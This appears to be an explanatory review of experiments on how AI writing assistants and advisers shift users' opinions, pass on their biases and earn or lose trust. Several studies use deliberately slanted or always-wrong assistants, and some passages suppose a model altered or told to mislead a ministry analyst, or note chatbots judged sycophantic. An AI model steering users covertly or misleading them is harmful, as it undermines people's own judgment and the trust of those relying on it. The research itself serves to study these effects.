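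The assistants saved little time. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,291 of the same writing sessions and found that people with an assistant took an average of 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for 109 to 112 seconds. People who wrote alone would have had suggestions on screen for only 72 seconds if they had received them at every pause. The researchers conclude that assisted writers spent at least 37 seconds of a four-minute task evaluating the model's ideas.

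### Testing, fracking and the death penalty

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, March 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. Four of the six researchers also worked on the 2023 experiment, so this is not an independent replication. However, it covers more topics and fills two gaps in the earlier design.

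A writing assistant's suggestions contain arguments, which can persuade people whether or not they appear as autocomplete. To separate the effect of the arguments from that of autocomplete, the first experiment had 1,485 people write about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing. A third group read the model's arguments as a list, then wrote without an assistant. The list changed people's opinions less than the suggestions did.

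*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, a single open conversation about universal basic income moved people about as far, although the topics and participants differed.

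To fill the second gap, the missing record of earlier opinions, the researchers asked 1,097 people in the second experiment for their views weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions, now from GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Unlike people who wrote alone, those who saw such suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the assistant's position.

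### How many people noticed?

About three quarters of the participants with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of people whose assistant was biased toward their own opinion noticed that it was unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose assistant was biased against it. Officials who already share a slanted assistant's leaning may therefore be most at risk, because its suggestions will look like common sense to them.

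Asking whether suggestions were "reasonable and balanced" combines two questions, which probably makes people look less observant than they were. Someone who noticed that the suggestions all pointed the same way could still agree with the phrase because each one seemed reasonable. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat and colleagues replayed 19 people's writing sessions to them and asked what they had been thinking. Several had noticed the slant, and one resented it enough to start arguing against the suggestions. Others felt in control because they could always delete what they had accepted. One denied any influence because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions", though that participant had no say in which ideas the assistant offered.

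### Why didn't warnings help?

In the second of the 2026 experiments, the researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in opinion, as Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. In several experiments with conversations, however, warnings had weakened persuasion.

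With 1,097 people divided among several groups, the experiment could have missed a small reduction. The warning may also have been too weakly worded. Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and a vague notice had no effect in conversations either. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that people making simulated medical decisions followed fewer wrong suggestions when a warning stressed the AI's risk of error rather than its accuracy.

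But more specific warnings have failed with writing assistance too. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary models that had not been deliberately biased. British participants wrote a paragraph about a political proposal, then received another that Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT had written from their notes, rating or paragraph. They could edit it until it reflected their opinion. In the main experiment, they edited only 23% of these paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. In a follow-up with 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a notice saying, for example, that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. They saw the notice before editing and again before choosing a version, but it didn't reliably change whether they edited the paragraph or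 which version they chose. The follow-up measured these decisions, not whether people's opinions changed.

A warning to distrust the assistant may fail because a writer judges each suggestion by whether she agrees with it, and the warning gives her no reason to reject a sentence that is true and well put. A debriefing may fail because it comes after she has written the essay. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work if it appeared alongside the biased suggestion.

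Changing the assistant worked better than warning its users. Röttger and colleagues had a model draft several paragraphs, then automatically selected the one likely to distort the writer's position least. This cut the exaggeration of people's political positions by 55%. However, writers then preferred the AI's version only 49% of the time, down from 59%, so a company that wants satisfied customers has little incentive to make the change. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help. That would at least prevent the assistant from choosing the starting point, but none of these experiments tested it.

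### How suggested words could change a mind

The suggestions may change people's opinions by telling them things they hadn't considered. That can't be the whole explanation, because the list also contained the model's arguments but had a weaker effect. People saw the list before writing and could skim it, while the suggestions arrived one at a time, just as people were deciding what to say. The comparison shows that the format matters, but not which part of it makes the difference.

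Another possibility is that people come to believe what they have written. Psychologists explain this in two ways. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when they have expressed something they don't believe, and they adjust the belief to relieve the discomfort. According to self-perception theory, people without a settled view infer what they think from what they have done, as an observer would, so a participant who has just written three sentences in favour of testing concludes that she must support it.

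Roughly 30% of participants in the first 2026 experiment accepted none of the suggested words. Dolan reports that their opinions shifted as well, which both theories seem to have trouble explaining. Williams-Ceci's own statement is more cautious: attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". An average that includes these participants could shift even if their own opinions did not.

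If users' opinions did move, a third explanation, biased scanning, fits well. It holds that suggestions bring one side's considerations to mind, and people then draw on those when asked for their opinion. One of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed said of misinformation and hate speech, "I wouldn't have thought of these things" without the suggestions. Across 1,291 writing sessions, the odds that a topic appeared in an essay were 3.97 times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. Counting only the words people had typed themselves, the odds were still 65% higher. Part of this link must run the other way, because an assistant that continues a person's text will suggest words about bullying to someone who has started writing about it. But people were randomly assigned an assistant, and those given the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness.

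This finding also makes it easier for the first two theories to explain the people who accepted no suggestions. They may have rejected the assistant's sentence and then made the same point in their own words, so they too could have come to believe what they wrote. Williams-Ceci says that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. An experiment in which people could read the suggestions but not accept them, and some wrote on a different subject, would help to separate the explanations.

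### An illustration: the options memo

In an invented example, the analyst has to draft an options memo, which sets out a minister's choices and the case for each. The ministry can keep its embassy staff in place or withdraw them before the ceasefire fails. No experiment has tested such a memo.

Suppose an official is writing a memo on whether to withdraw embassy staff, using an assistant that favours withdrawal. She types "The main risk of staying is", and the assistant adds "that a sudden collapse would leave no time for an orderly evacuation". That is true, so she accepts it. She starts the next paragraph with "If we withdraw", and it offers "staff can continue most of their work remotely", which is arguable but sounds fine. She had meant to say that the embassy is the only place where both sides still talk to each other, but that point now gets one sentence on the second page. A colleague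 who checked the memo would find nothing false in it. But the memo favours withdrawal, and she may too by the time the minister asks for her opinion.

The assistant may also affect how the minister reads the memo. In experiments by Röttger and colleagues, readers who didn't know about the AI rated the same writers 7.8 points out of 100 more confident in AI-assisted paragraphs than in paragraphs they had written themselves. The gap was largest, at 18.3 points, for writers whose own paragraphs sounded least sure. AI-written paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than human ones. An analyst who puts the risk of collapse at 40% could come across as more certain than they are.

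### Lasting effects and professional writers

The experiments with slanted assistants measured opinions soon after people finished writing, so nobody knows whether the shift lasts a week. It might fade as much as the effect of the AI persuaders tested by Hackenburg and colleagues, which fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 months later. But an official may use the same assistant every day, and her memo stays on file even if her opinion drifts back. She may have to defend it in meetings or copy from it when she writes the next one.

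These experiments also provide little evidence about people who know the subject professionally. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media partly because people rarely have entrenched views on it. The closest evidence comes from doctors, who were given whole drafts rather than suggested phrases. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six cancer specialists answered simulated patient messages, first unaided and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. Their unaided replies averaged 34 words, their edited replies 160, and the drafts 169. The edited replies were also closer in content to the drafts than to the unaided replies. Compared with the unaided replies, the drafts were less likely to include instructions to come in and more likely to include self-care advice. Nobody measured whether the doctors' judgment of the cases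 had changed, so they may simply have left harmless extra text in place.

People may also miss mistakes in AI-generated drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors let two thirds of the faulty drafts through, and only one doctor fixed all four.

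By contrast, in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, a statistical classifier could barely do better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The researchers also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. These doctors could write from their own observations of patients, whereas the cancer specialists had only a short written scenario.

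## Do people keep an AI's bias after they stop using it?

Suppose the ministry finds out that the analyst's model overestimates the risk of a ceasefire collapsing, and switches it off. That solves the problem if the model only influenced the estimates she made while using it. But after months of reading its forecasts, she may have learned to make the same error, for example by treating every exchange of fire at a checkpoint as a sign of collapse.

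Bias inheritance means that people keep making an AI system's systematic error in their own judgments after they stop using it. Researchers need questions with a known right answer, so the experiments test far simpler judgments than an analyst's, mostly about coloured dots and photographs of faces.

### An invented disease

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people sort pictures that supposedly showed tissue samples. Each picture was a square of 2,500 cells, some dark pink and some light yellow. Half the participants learned that samples with more dark cells were positive for "Lindsay Syndrome", an invented disease, and samples with more light cells were negative. The other half learned the opposite rule, with the AI's errors reversed to match. Everyone practised first and had to get at least five of six samples right.

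People in the AI-assisted groups then saw a label above each sample reading "positive" or "negative". The AI and the disease were both fictitious, and the researchers had fixed the labels in advance. The labels were right for every mixture of colours except 40% dark cells and 60% light cells, which was always labelled positive although the rule made it negative. In the first two experiments, ten of the 60 labels were wrong.

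The first experiment, with 169 psychology students, tested only whether people followed the AI's labels. Those with the AI got an average of 2.2 of the ten critical samples wrong, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, also tested whether people kept the AI's bias after they stopped using it. The AI group sorted 60 samples with the AI and then 25 without it, while a control group sorted all 85 without it.

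In the third experiment, 197 people sorted 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it. About half had the AI for the first 40 samples, and the rest had it for the second 40. The table shows how often each group misclassified the critical samples.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Second experiment: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
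| Third experiment: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, people made roughly half as many errors after they stopped using the AI, but still more than three times as many as the control group. In the third, the error rate fell from 37% to 33%, which was not a statistically significant change. Errors on the other mixtures stayed at 5% or below in both experiments, so people had not simply become tired or careless.

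People also carried the AI's bias over to samples it had never labelled. The unassisted phases included five samples that resembled the ones the AI got wrong but had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified 58% of these in the direction of its bias, while the control group classified 43% that way. In the third, the figures were 74% for people who had already used the AI and 53% for people who hadn't used it yet.

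### What changing the order adds

Sorting samples alone first didn't protect people. The researchers had expected it to, because people would start the AI phase knowing that they could do the task. The group that started alone misclassified 7% of the critical samples before the labels appeared and 37% after. These were the same people applying the same rule, so a lack of ability can't explain their errors.

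The reversed order also allows a comparison within the second phase. The group that saw wrong labels made about as many errors as the group that saw no labels but had used the AI earlier. In the unassisted phases, the error rate was 33% after using the AI and 7% before using it. Fatigue may have contributed to this difference, because the 33% came from later in the session, but the control group's errors in the second experiment didn't rise over time, which suggests that fatigue wasn't the cause.

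*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised trial in which trainee teachers who answered each case before seeing the AI's advice copied fewer misleading recommendations than trainees who saw the advice first. An analyst who writes down her own estimate before each consultation may therefore be better protected than one who only used to work without a model.

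### Could participants have seen the error?

Participants could notice the AI's mistakes, and many did. The control groups show that the critical samples were easy to classify, and 58% of the people who used the AI in the second experiment, and 81% in the third, said afterwards that they had detected mistakes in its advice. The question may have prompted some of them to say so, and the people who noticed mistakes may not be the ones who went on to repeat them. Still, inheriting the AI's bias can't depend on everyone believing that the AI was perfect, since most participants reported mistakes.

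Vicente and Matute found something similar in the first of three experiments on warnings, published in 2026. People who were given no information about the AI's accuracy estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. They still followed it on 29% of the critical samples, so people can evidently know roughly how often an adviser is wrong without knowing which of its answers to reject.

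People also varied widely around these averages. In the unassisted phase of the second experiment, the standard deviation of the error rate (31 points) was much larger than the average (18%). Because an error rate can't go below zero, this suggests that many people rarely or never repeated the AI's error, while a minority repeated it on most of the critical samples.

### The effect replicated, with a warning attached

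The third of the 2026 experiments is the best replication because it again included a control group that never used the AI. It had 243 participants, and this time the AI was always wrong about samples with 60% dark cells. Participants who used the AI without a warning misclassified 35% of these samples while it was on and 24% after it was removed. The control group misclassified 4% and 6% in the same two phases.

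Another group read beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Their error rate was 32% with the AI and 15% after it was removed. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced inheritance of the bias, since this group no longer differed significantly from the control group once the AI was gone. But it didn't differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the warning had any effect. The second experiment gives stronger support. After the AI was removed, warned participants misclassified about 14% of the critical samples, while unwarned participants misclassified about 28%, and the overall difference between the groups was significant. Information about the AI's errors did not reliably stop people from extending its bias to the ambiguous samples in either of the first two experiments.

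These findings all come from one pair of researchers using one task. In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, Joseph Kvedar, a dermatologist who edits a journal of digital medicine, called the design of the 2023 experiments "almost flawless" as psychology but said they had very limited implications for doctors. None of the participants had medical training, and unlike reading real scans, the task followed a rule that anyone could learn in two minutes.

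### From people to a machine and back

A biased AI often gets its bias from people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a small bias from one group of people into a trained AI system and then into a second group.

Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition system on these 5,000 judgments, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

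The system amplified the bias because the human judgments were inconsistent. Suppose that people's answers were random except that 53% of them were "sad". The faces would then be no help in predicting the answers, so the best strategy would be to guess "sad" every time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the system on such random labels, it did that. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same small bias, the bias stayed at three points. Real human answers fell between these extremes.

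In the last stage, 50 new people judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the system's answer and could then change theirs. The researchers focused on the first answers, which people couldn't have copied because they hadn't yet seen the system's answer for that set. Before using the system, people had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Their first answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials with the system and 61.4% in the last block.

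Answering before seeing the AI's answer may stop an analyst from copying a particular wrong answer, as it did for the trainee teachers, but it doesn't fully protect her. The people judging faces always answered first, and their own answers still drifted.

### Learning from people instead

Glickman and Sharot repeated the chain with people in place of the AI. A second group studied the first group's answers and then chose "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more often than the first group. People who interacted with the second group showed no learned bias, choosing "more sad" 51.5% of the time compared with 50.6% beforehand. They changed their answers in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for people who disagreed with the AI.

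The machine may have had more influence because of what it answered or because of what people thought of it. To find out, the researchers swapped the descriptions:

| What people saw | What they believed it was | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI answers | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Human answers | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |

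The AI's answers were more biased and more consistent than the human ones, which made their pattern easier to learn. People also learned more from the same answers when they believed that a machine had given them. The human partners leaned towards "sad" by five points and the AI by 15, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would pick up as much bias from a human colleague who was as biased as the machine.

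### Accurate systems teach too

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. They worked with three simple algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one made large random errors. With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates were 2.7 points too high, up from 0.6 points at the start. This increase was only about a twelfth of the algorithm's bias, but it grew with practice in a follow-up.

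With the accurate algorithm, the average error in people's own estimates fell from 15.0 points to 13.5, and in a follow-up with more practice it fell by 3.6 points. People said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence from both. An analyst may therefore be sincere but mistaken when she reports that she learned a lot from a model's good forecasts and ignored the bad ones.

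These experiments with faces and dots show that people learn an AI's bias, but they don't test whether the bias lasts after the AI is gone, because the AI was still there when people's judgments drifted. A third experiment comes closer to testing this. Participants saw pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. They picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterwards, with the pictures gone. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28% to 27%.

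### Language models and working professionals

Few of the newer studies directly test whether people keep an AI's bias after they stop using it. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports that biased recommendations strongly shifted people's judgments about men and women, and that the result held in a replication twice the size. But the replication compared judgments before and during the recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the shift lasted after they stopped.

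The closest thing to a test on skilled forecasters who use language models found no clear evidence that they absorb the models' biases. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) studied 179 questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If forecasters had absorbed the models' biases, the site's collective forecasts should have moved towards the models' answers. They did, but mainly because the later forecasts and the models' answers were both closer to what eventually happened. Once Spiro allowed for this, the collective forecast moved 0.23 points for every ten points that separated it from the models' answer, with a confidence interval from −0.27 to 0.73.

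That interval makes a large influence on the crowd unlikely, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It compared forecasts from early 2023, when few people could have used a chatbot for long, with the answers of later models. Nobody recorded which forecasters used AI or had them stop using it. The site's forecasts were much more accurate than the models', so its members had good reason to ignore the models.

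Spiro also found that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models by now, tended to be wrong about the same questions in the same direction. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. A ministry that replaces a faulty model with another company's may therefore keep exposing its analysts to the same errors.

Evidence from medicine is mixed. Vicente and Matute describe a 2024 case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians who repeatedly saw a model's predictions about a kidney condition in children unintentionally changed how they made decisions. A case study can't rule out other causes as well as an experiment can. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. Those who had AI help during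 training were later more accurate even without it, so what they kept from the AI was mostly helpful.

However, novices who trained with the AI had more errors in common than those who had it only while making diagnoses. That is a disadvantage when a hospital or ministry combines several people's judgments, because shared errors don't cancel out. In the second experiment, novices who had the AI during an earlier round of diagnoses did better afterwards and had fewer errors in common. When and how people use a system evidently affects what they learn from it.

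### Why might a bias persist?

Vicente and Matute suggest that their participants may have needed time to return to careful work after relying on the AI. Withdrawing help can hurt performance. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had been using AI solved 76% of the final reading problems without it, compared with 89% in a control group, and skipped more of them. But a general loss of effort should cause many kinds of mistakes, whereas Vicente and Matute's participants mostly repeated the AI's. Their errors should also have become less frequent as they got used to working alone, but there was little sign of this in the third experiment.

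That leaves three explanations, which make different predictions about an analyst whose model has gone.

| Explanation | How long the bias should last | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| She learned a wrong rule from the AI's examples | As long as she remembers and uses the rule | Feedback on the kind of case the AI got wrong |
| She moved her threshold for a decision | Until her old standard returns with practice | Feedback on borderline cases in general |
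| She trusts the source | As long as she believes that the AI was right | Evidence that the AI was faulty |

The simplest explanation for why people extended the AI's error to samples it had never labelled is that they had learned a wrong rule. The AI had in effect shown them ten examples in which 40% dark cells counted as positive, and the equal mixtures looked much the same. This explanation also fits the novices learning to read scans, since they could apply what they had learned to new patients.

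The threshold explanation needs some terms from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they demand. Suppose an analyst predicts collapse for 70% of the ceasefires that later collapse (her hit rate, H) and for 30% of those that hold (her false-alarm rate, F). The theory converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, written Z, and then computes

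sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

At first, her sensitivity is 1.05 and her threshold is 0. After a year of using an alarmist model, she predicts collapse for 84% of the ceasefires that fail and 48% of those that hold. Her sensitivity is still about 1.04, but her threshold has dropped to −0.47. If half of all ceasefires collapse, her accuracy falls only from 70% to 68%, so a ministry that checks only accuracy would miss the change in her threshold.

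In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. People who received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time needed less evidence before saying yes than people who worked alone, although their overall accuracy was no different. People who could explore the evidence with the AI but got no recommendation needed roughly as much evidence as those who worked alone. The experiment had no final phase without AI, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts after people stop using it.

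Older research on perception suggests that they might. In *Influence of biased feedback on performance in a Vernier discrimination task*, people got worse at judging how lines were aligned when the feedback was biased, and rebounded when it stopped. *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* reports that people's bias towards one answer shrinks as they practise with feedback. Many of the people judging faces also leaned towards "sad" at first, but this disappeared within a few blocks, before they interacted with the AI.

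The tissue experiments can't easily separate a wrong rule from a moved threshold, because somebody who now requires only 40% dark cells for a positive has arguably both learned a wrong rule and moved their threshold. *Dissecting the Roles of Supervised and Unsupervised Learning in Perceptual Discrimination Judgments* describes experiments in which wrong feedback on very hard cases moved people's thresholds and so biased their answers on easier ones. The 2026 replication shows faint signs of this. After the AI was removed, the people who had used it made errors on 3% to 4% of samples with 70% dark cells, while the control group made none. They also made fewer errors than the control group on samples with just under 50% dark cells, as a moved threshold would predict. These differences are small, and people may also have learned from the AI's labels, which were correct for both kinds of sample.

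Trust strengthens the effect, since people learned more from the same answers when they thought the answers came from an AI. In the first two tissue experiments, people who repeated more of the AI's errors also rated it as more helpful and accurate. But they could have rated it highly because they hadn't noticed the errors, and the link disappeared in the third experiment. Trust alone also doesn't easily explain why so many people repeated the errors of a system that they knew made mistakes. And if trust were the only cause, telling people about the bias afterwards should undo it, but this didn't work for people who had written with a slanted assistant.

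### Minutes, not months

The 2026 tissue experiments took 13 to 14 minutes in total, so the "later" judgments came within minutes of the AI's last label. Glickman and Sharot say that nobody yet knows whether the bias they found lasts. None of the experiments that measured an inherited bias retested people after a week or gave them feedback to see how quickly the bias went away. They show that people can carry an error from one task to the next, but they don't show a lasting change in an expert's judgment.

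The participants also had no judgment to return to, apart from a rule they had learned a few minutes earlier. An analyst has years of earlier cases, which may pull her back towards her old standard. But she would have spent months with the model instead of ten minutes. Celeste Kidd, a psychologist quoted by Scientific American, suggests that police officials in Santa Cruz, California, may have internalised the bias of the crime-prediction software that the city banned in 2020 after years of use. Her worry is reasonable, but she offers no measurements.

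A ministry could run the missing test when it retires a model. It would ask analysts to judge a set of past cases that day and a similar set three months later. It would tell some analysts how the model had been wrong and show others the outcomes of the cases they had judged. If the bias came from a wrong rule, seeing those outcomes would matter most, and analysts rarely see them in their ordinary work. It takes months to learn whether a ceasefire holds, and an analyst may need years to see enough similar ones to notice that her rule is wrong.

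## Can people learn when to distrust an AI adviser?

An analyst who realised early that her model was unreliable could stop using it before she adopted its errors. People learn which colleagues to trust partly from their track records, and they could judge a model the same way. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. In four preregistered experiments, people discussed a series of questions with an adviser, and the researchers controlled how often it was right.

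### From first answer to final test

The third experiment had 420 participants, all psychology students at one American university. They first answered 30 two-choice questions alone and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether a bath full to the brim, with a block of ice floating in it, will overflow when the ice melts (it won't). The researchers wanted hard questions, and 90 other students who tried them got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

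About half of the participants then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes per question. The instructions warned that the adviser might not always be correct.

Some students have an assistant that always argues for the wrong answer. Their first four conversations cover questions they answered with high confidence, two correctly and two incorrectly. The assistant disputes the right answers and supports the wrong ones. After each conversation, the students answer again, and those in the feedback group then see the correct answer. After four conversations, the feedback group knows that the assistant has been wrong every time. Students who get feedback and have a helpful assistant learn that it has been right every time.

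The test is the fifth conversation, which covers the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). In this conversation the assistant argues for the wrong answer, whatever its earlier record. The table shows how many students switched to that answer. It also covers the other half of the participants, who got a one-line hint naming an answer instead of a conversation.

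| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people relied on the helpful assistant far more than on the unhelpful one, which was always wrong. Without feedback, they relied slightly more on the unhelpful one, but that difference could easily be chance.

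Feedback taught people to trust as well as to distrust. The final advice was always false, so the 67% who followed it after seeing the assistant proved right four times gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Without feedback, only 38% did so. In a simple average of the two conversation groups, 44% were misled with feedback and 43% without. Feedback therefore helps only if an adviser's past accuracy predicts its next answer, which it would not do for a model that someone had altered to mislead people about one ceasefire.

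### When people are unsure of their own answer

In the first two experiments, the final question was the one the student felt least sure about, and the assistant was right about it half the time. Both experiments also included a mixed assistant, which was right in two of the first four conversations. The 123 students in the first experiment got feedback, but the 128 in the second did not.

| Assistant's record | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, no feedback |
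|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

The researchers estimated that about 40% of these students would have switched answers by chance, given how unsure they were. Even after seeing four errors in a row, the students followed the always-wrong assistant significantly more often than that. This experiment is closer to an analyst's situation than the third experiment, because people mostly consult a model about things they don't already know.

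People relied on the assistant heavily from the first conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to start out wary and trust it more as it proved itself. The researchers conclude that people mostly lose trust rather than gain it. In the third experiment, however, the gap between 67% and 38% suggests that a confirmed good record did add trust when people were sure of their own answer.

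### Noticing errors without distrusting the source

People without feedback could partly tell good advice from bad. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. Yet students who had resisted several false answers were no more sceptical in the final conversation. The researchers suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

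Those who did learn that the assistant was unreliable could not tell why. In the first experiment, students who had seen the always-wrong assistant's errors thought it about equally likely that it was making mistakes (5.7 on a seven-point scale) and that somebody had told it to mislead them (5.9). An analyst who notices repeated errors in her model's output may likewise report a software fault when the cause is sabotage.

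Feedback also often fails to change people's opinion of an AI. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each did 30 tasks in grammar, travel planning and answering questions about images. After every task they learned whether the AI had been right, then used a slider to rate how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases the rating didn't change. When it did, the average change was about the size given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs. People whose ratings never changed ended up 29.5 points from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21.1 for the others. Some of them may have changed their minds slightly without moving the slider.

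People's first impression of an adviser can also persist after its reliability changes. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people got immediate feedback on how well they performed with an automated aid. Their trust depended on the aid's initial reliability but did not follow later changes. If an update makes the analyst's model worse, she may go on trusting it as much as the old version.

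### What conversation adds

In the third experiment overall, 42% of people switched to the wrong answer after a conversation and 17% after a hint. The assistant's track record had an effect in both cases, but on the main measure the effect was not significantly larger in conversation. The simplest explanation is that people learn how reliable the assistant's answers are, and that its arguments have a separate persuasive effect. The experiment provided little evidence that a few friendly chats build a special kind of trust.

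Asking a model only for its conclusion would probably reduce its influence on an official, but it wouldn't help her tell true advice from false. In the early rounds without feedback, people adopted 25% of the true hints that contradicted them and 32% of the false ones, so they could not tell the two apart. Conversation persuaded them of more falsehoods, but it also gave them arguments to judge.

### Human advisers

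The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants recruited online. Everyone who received advice got feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time, including conversations in which the adviser supported the person's existing answer. In first conversations where the adviser disagreed with the person, before either kind of adviser had a track record, the model persuaded 83% of people and the humans persuaded 50%.

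A record of being right also helped the model more than it helped human advisers. In the final conversation, the model persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, which is not a reliable difference.

One reason may be that the human advisers explained their answers badly. They knew no more about the questions than the people they advised, and 35% of them made false statements even when arguing for the correct answer, compared with 5% for the model. One claimed that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". Someone who reads that may attribute the adviser's success to luck. People would give a knowledgeable colleague more credit for a good record, so we can't infer much from this comparison about whether an analyst would trust a model over an experienced head of department.

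Thinking more highly of an AI adviser does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three conditions.

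### When truth helps

People wouldn't need feedback to know when to distrust an AI adviser if its false arguments were less convincing than its true ones. To test this, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with the participant, who couldn't tell from the model's record whether it was right this time. The models succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood.

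This advantage depended on how sure people were. It was about one percentage point at 50% confidence and about 17 at 90%. It grew mainly because people who were right were harder to persuade when they were more confident. Their estimated chance of being persuaded fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90%. Among people who were wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77% over the same range.

Confidence doesn't reliably protect people, though, because 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The advantage of truth may also shrink as models improve. GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned a false position when people resisted, while GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations. Part of that difference arose because the researchers had removed the questions on which GPT-4.5 gave in most often.

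### Who resists?

Students in the first three experiments completed a questionnaire about traits that might make them easy to persuade. The trait most clearly linked to persuasion was need for cognition, a liking for effortful thinking. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on it were 3.9 points less likely to be persuaded. After correction for the number of traits tested, this result was borderline, but a similar effect on changes in confidence remained. The 3.9-point difference is small compared with the 46-point difference that the assistant's record made when people got feedback.

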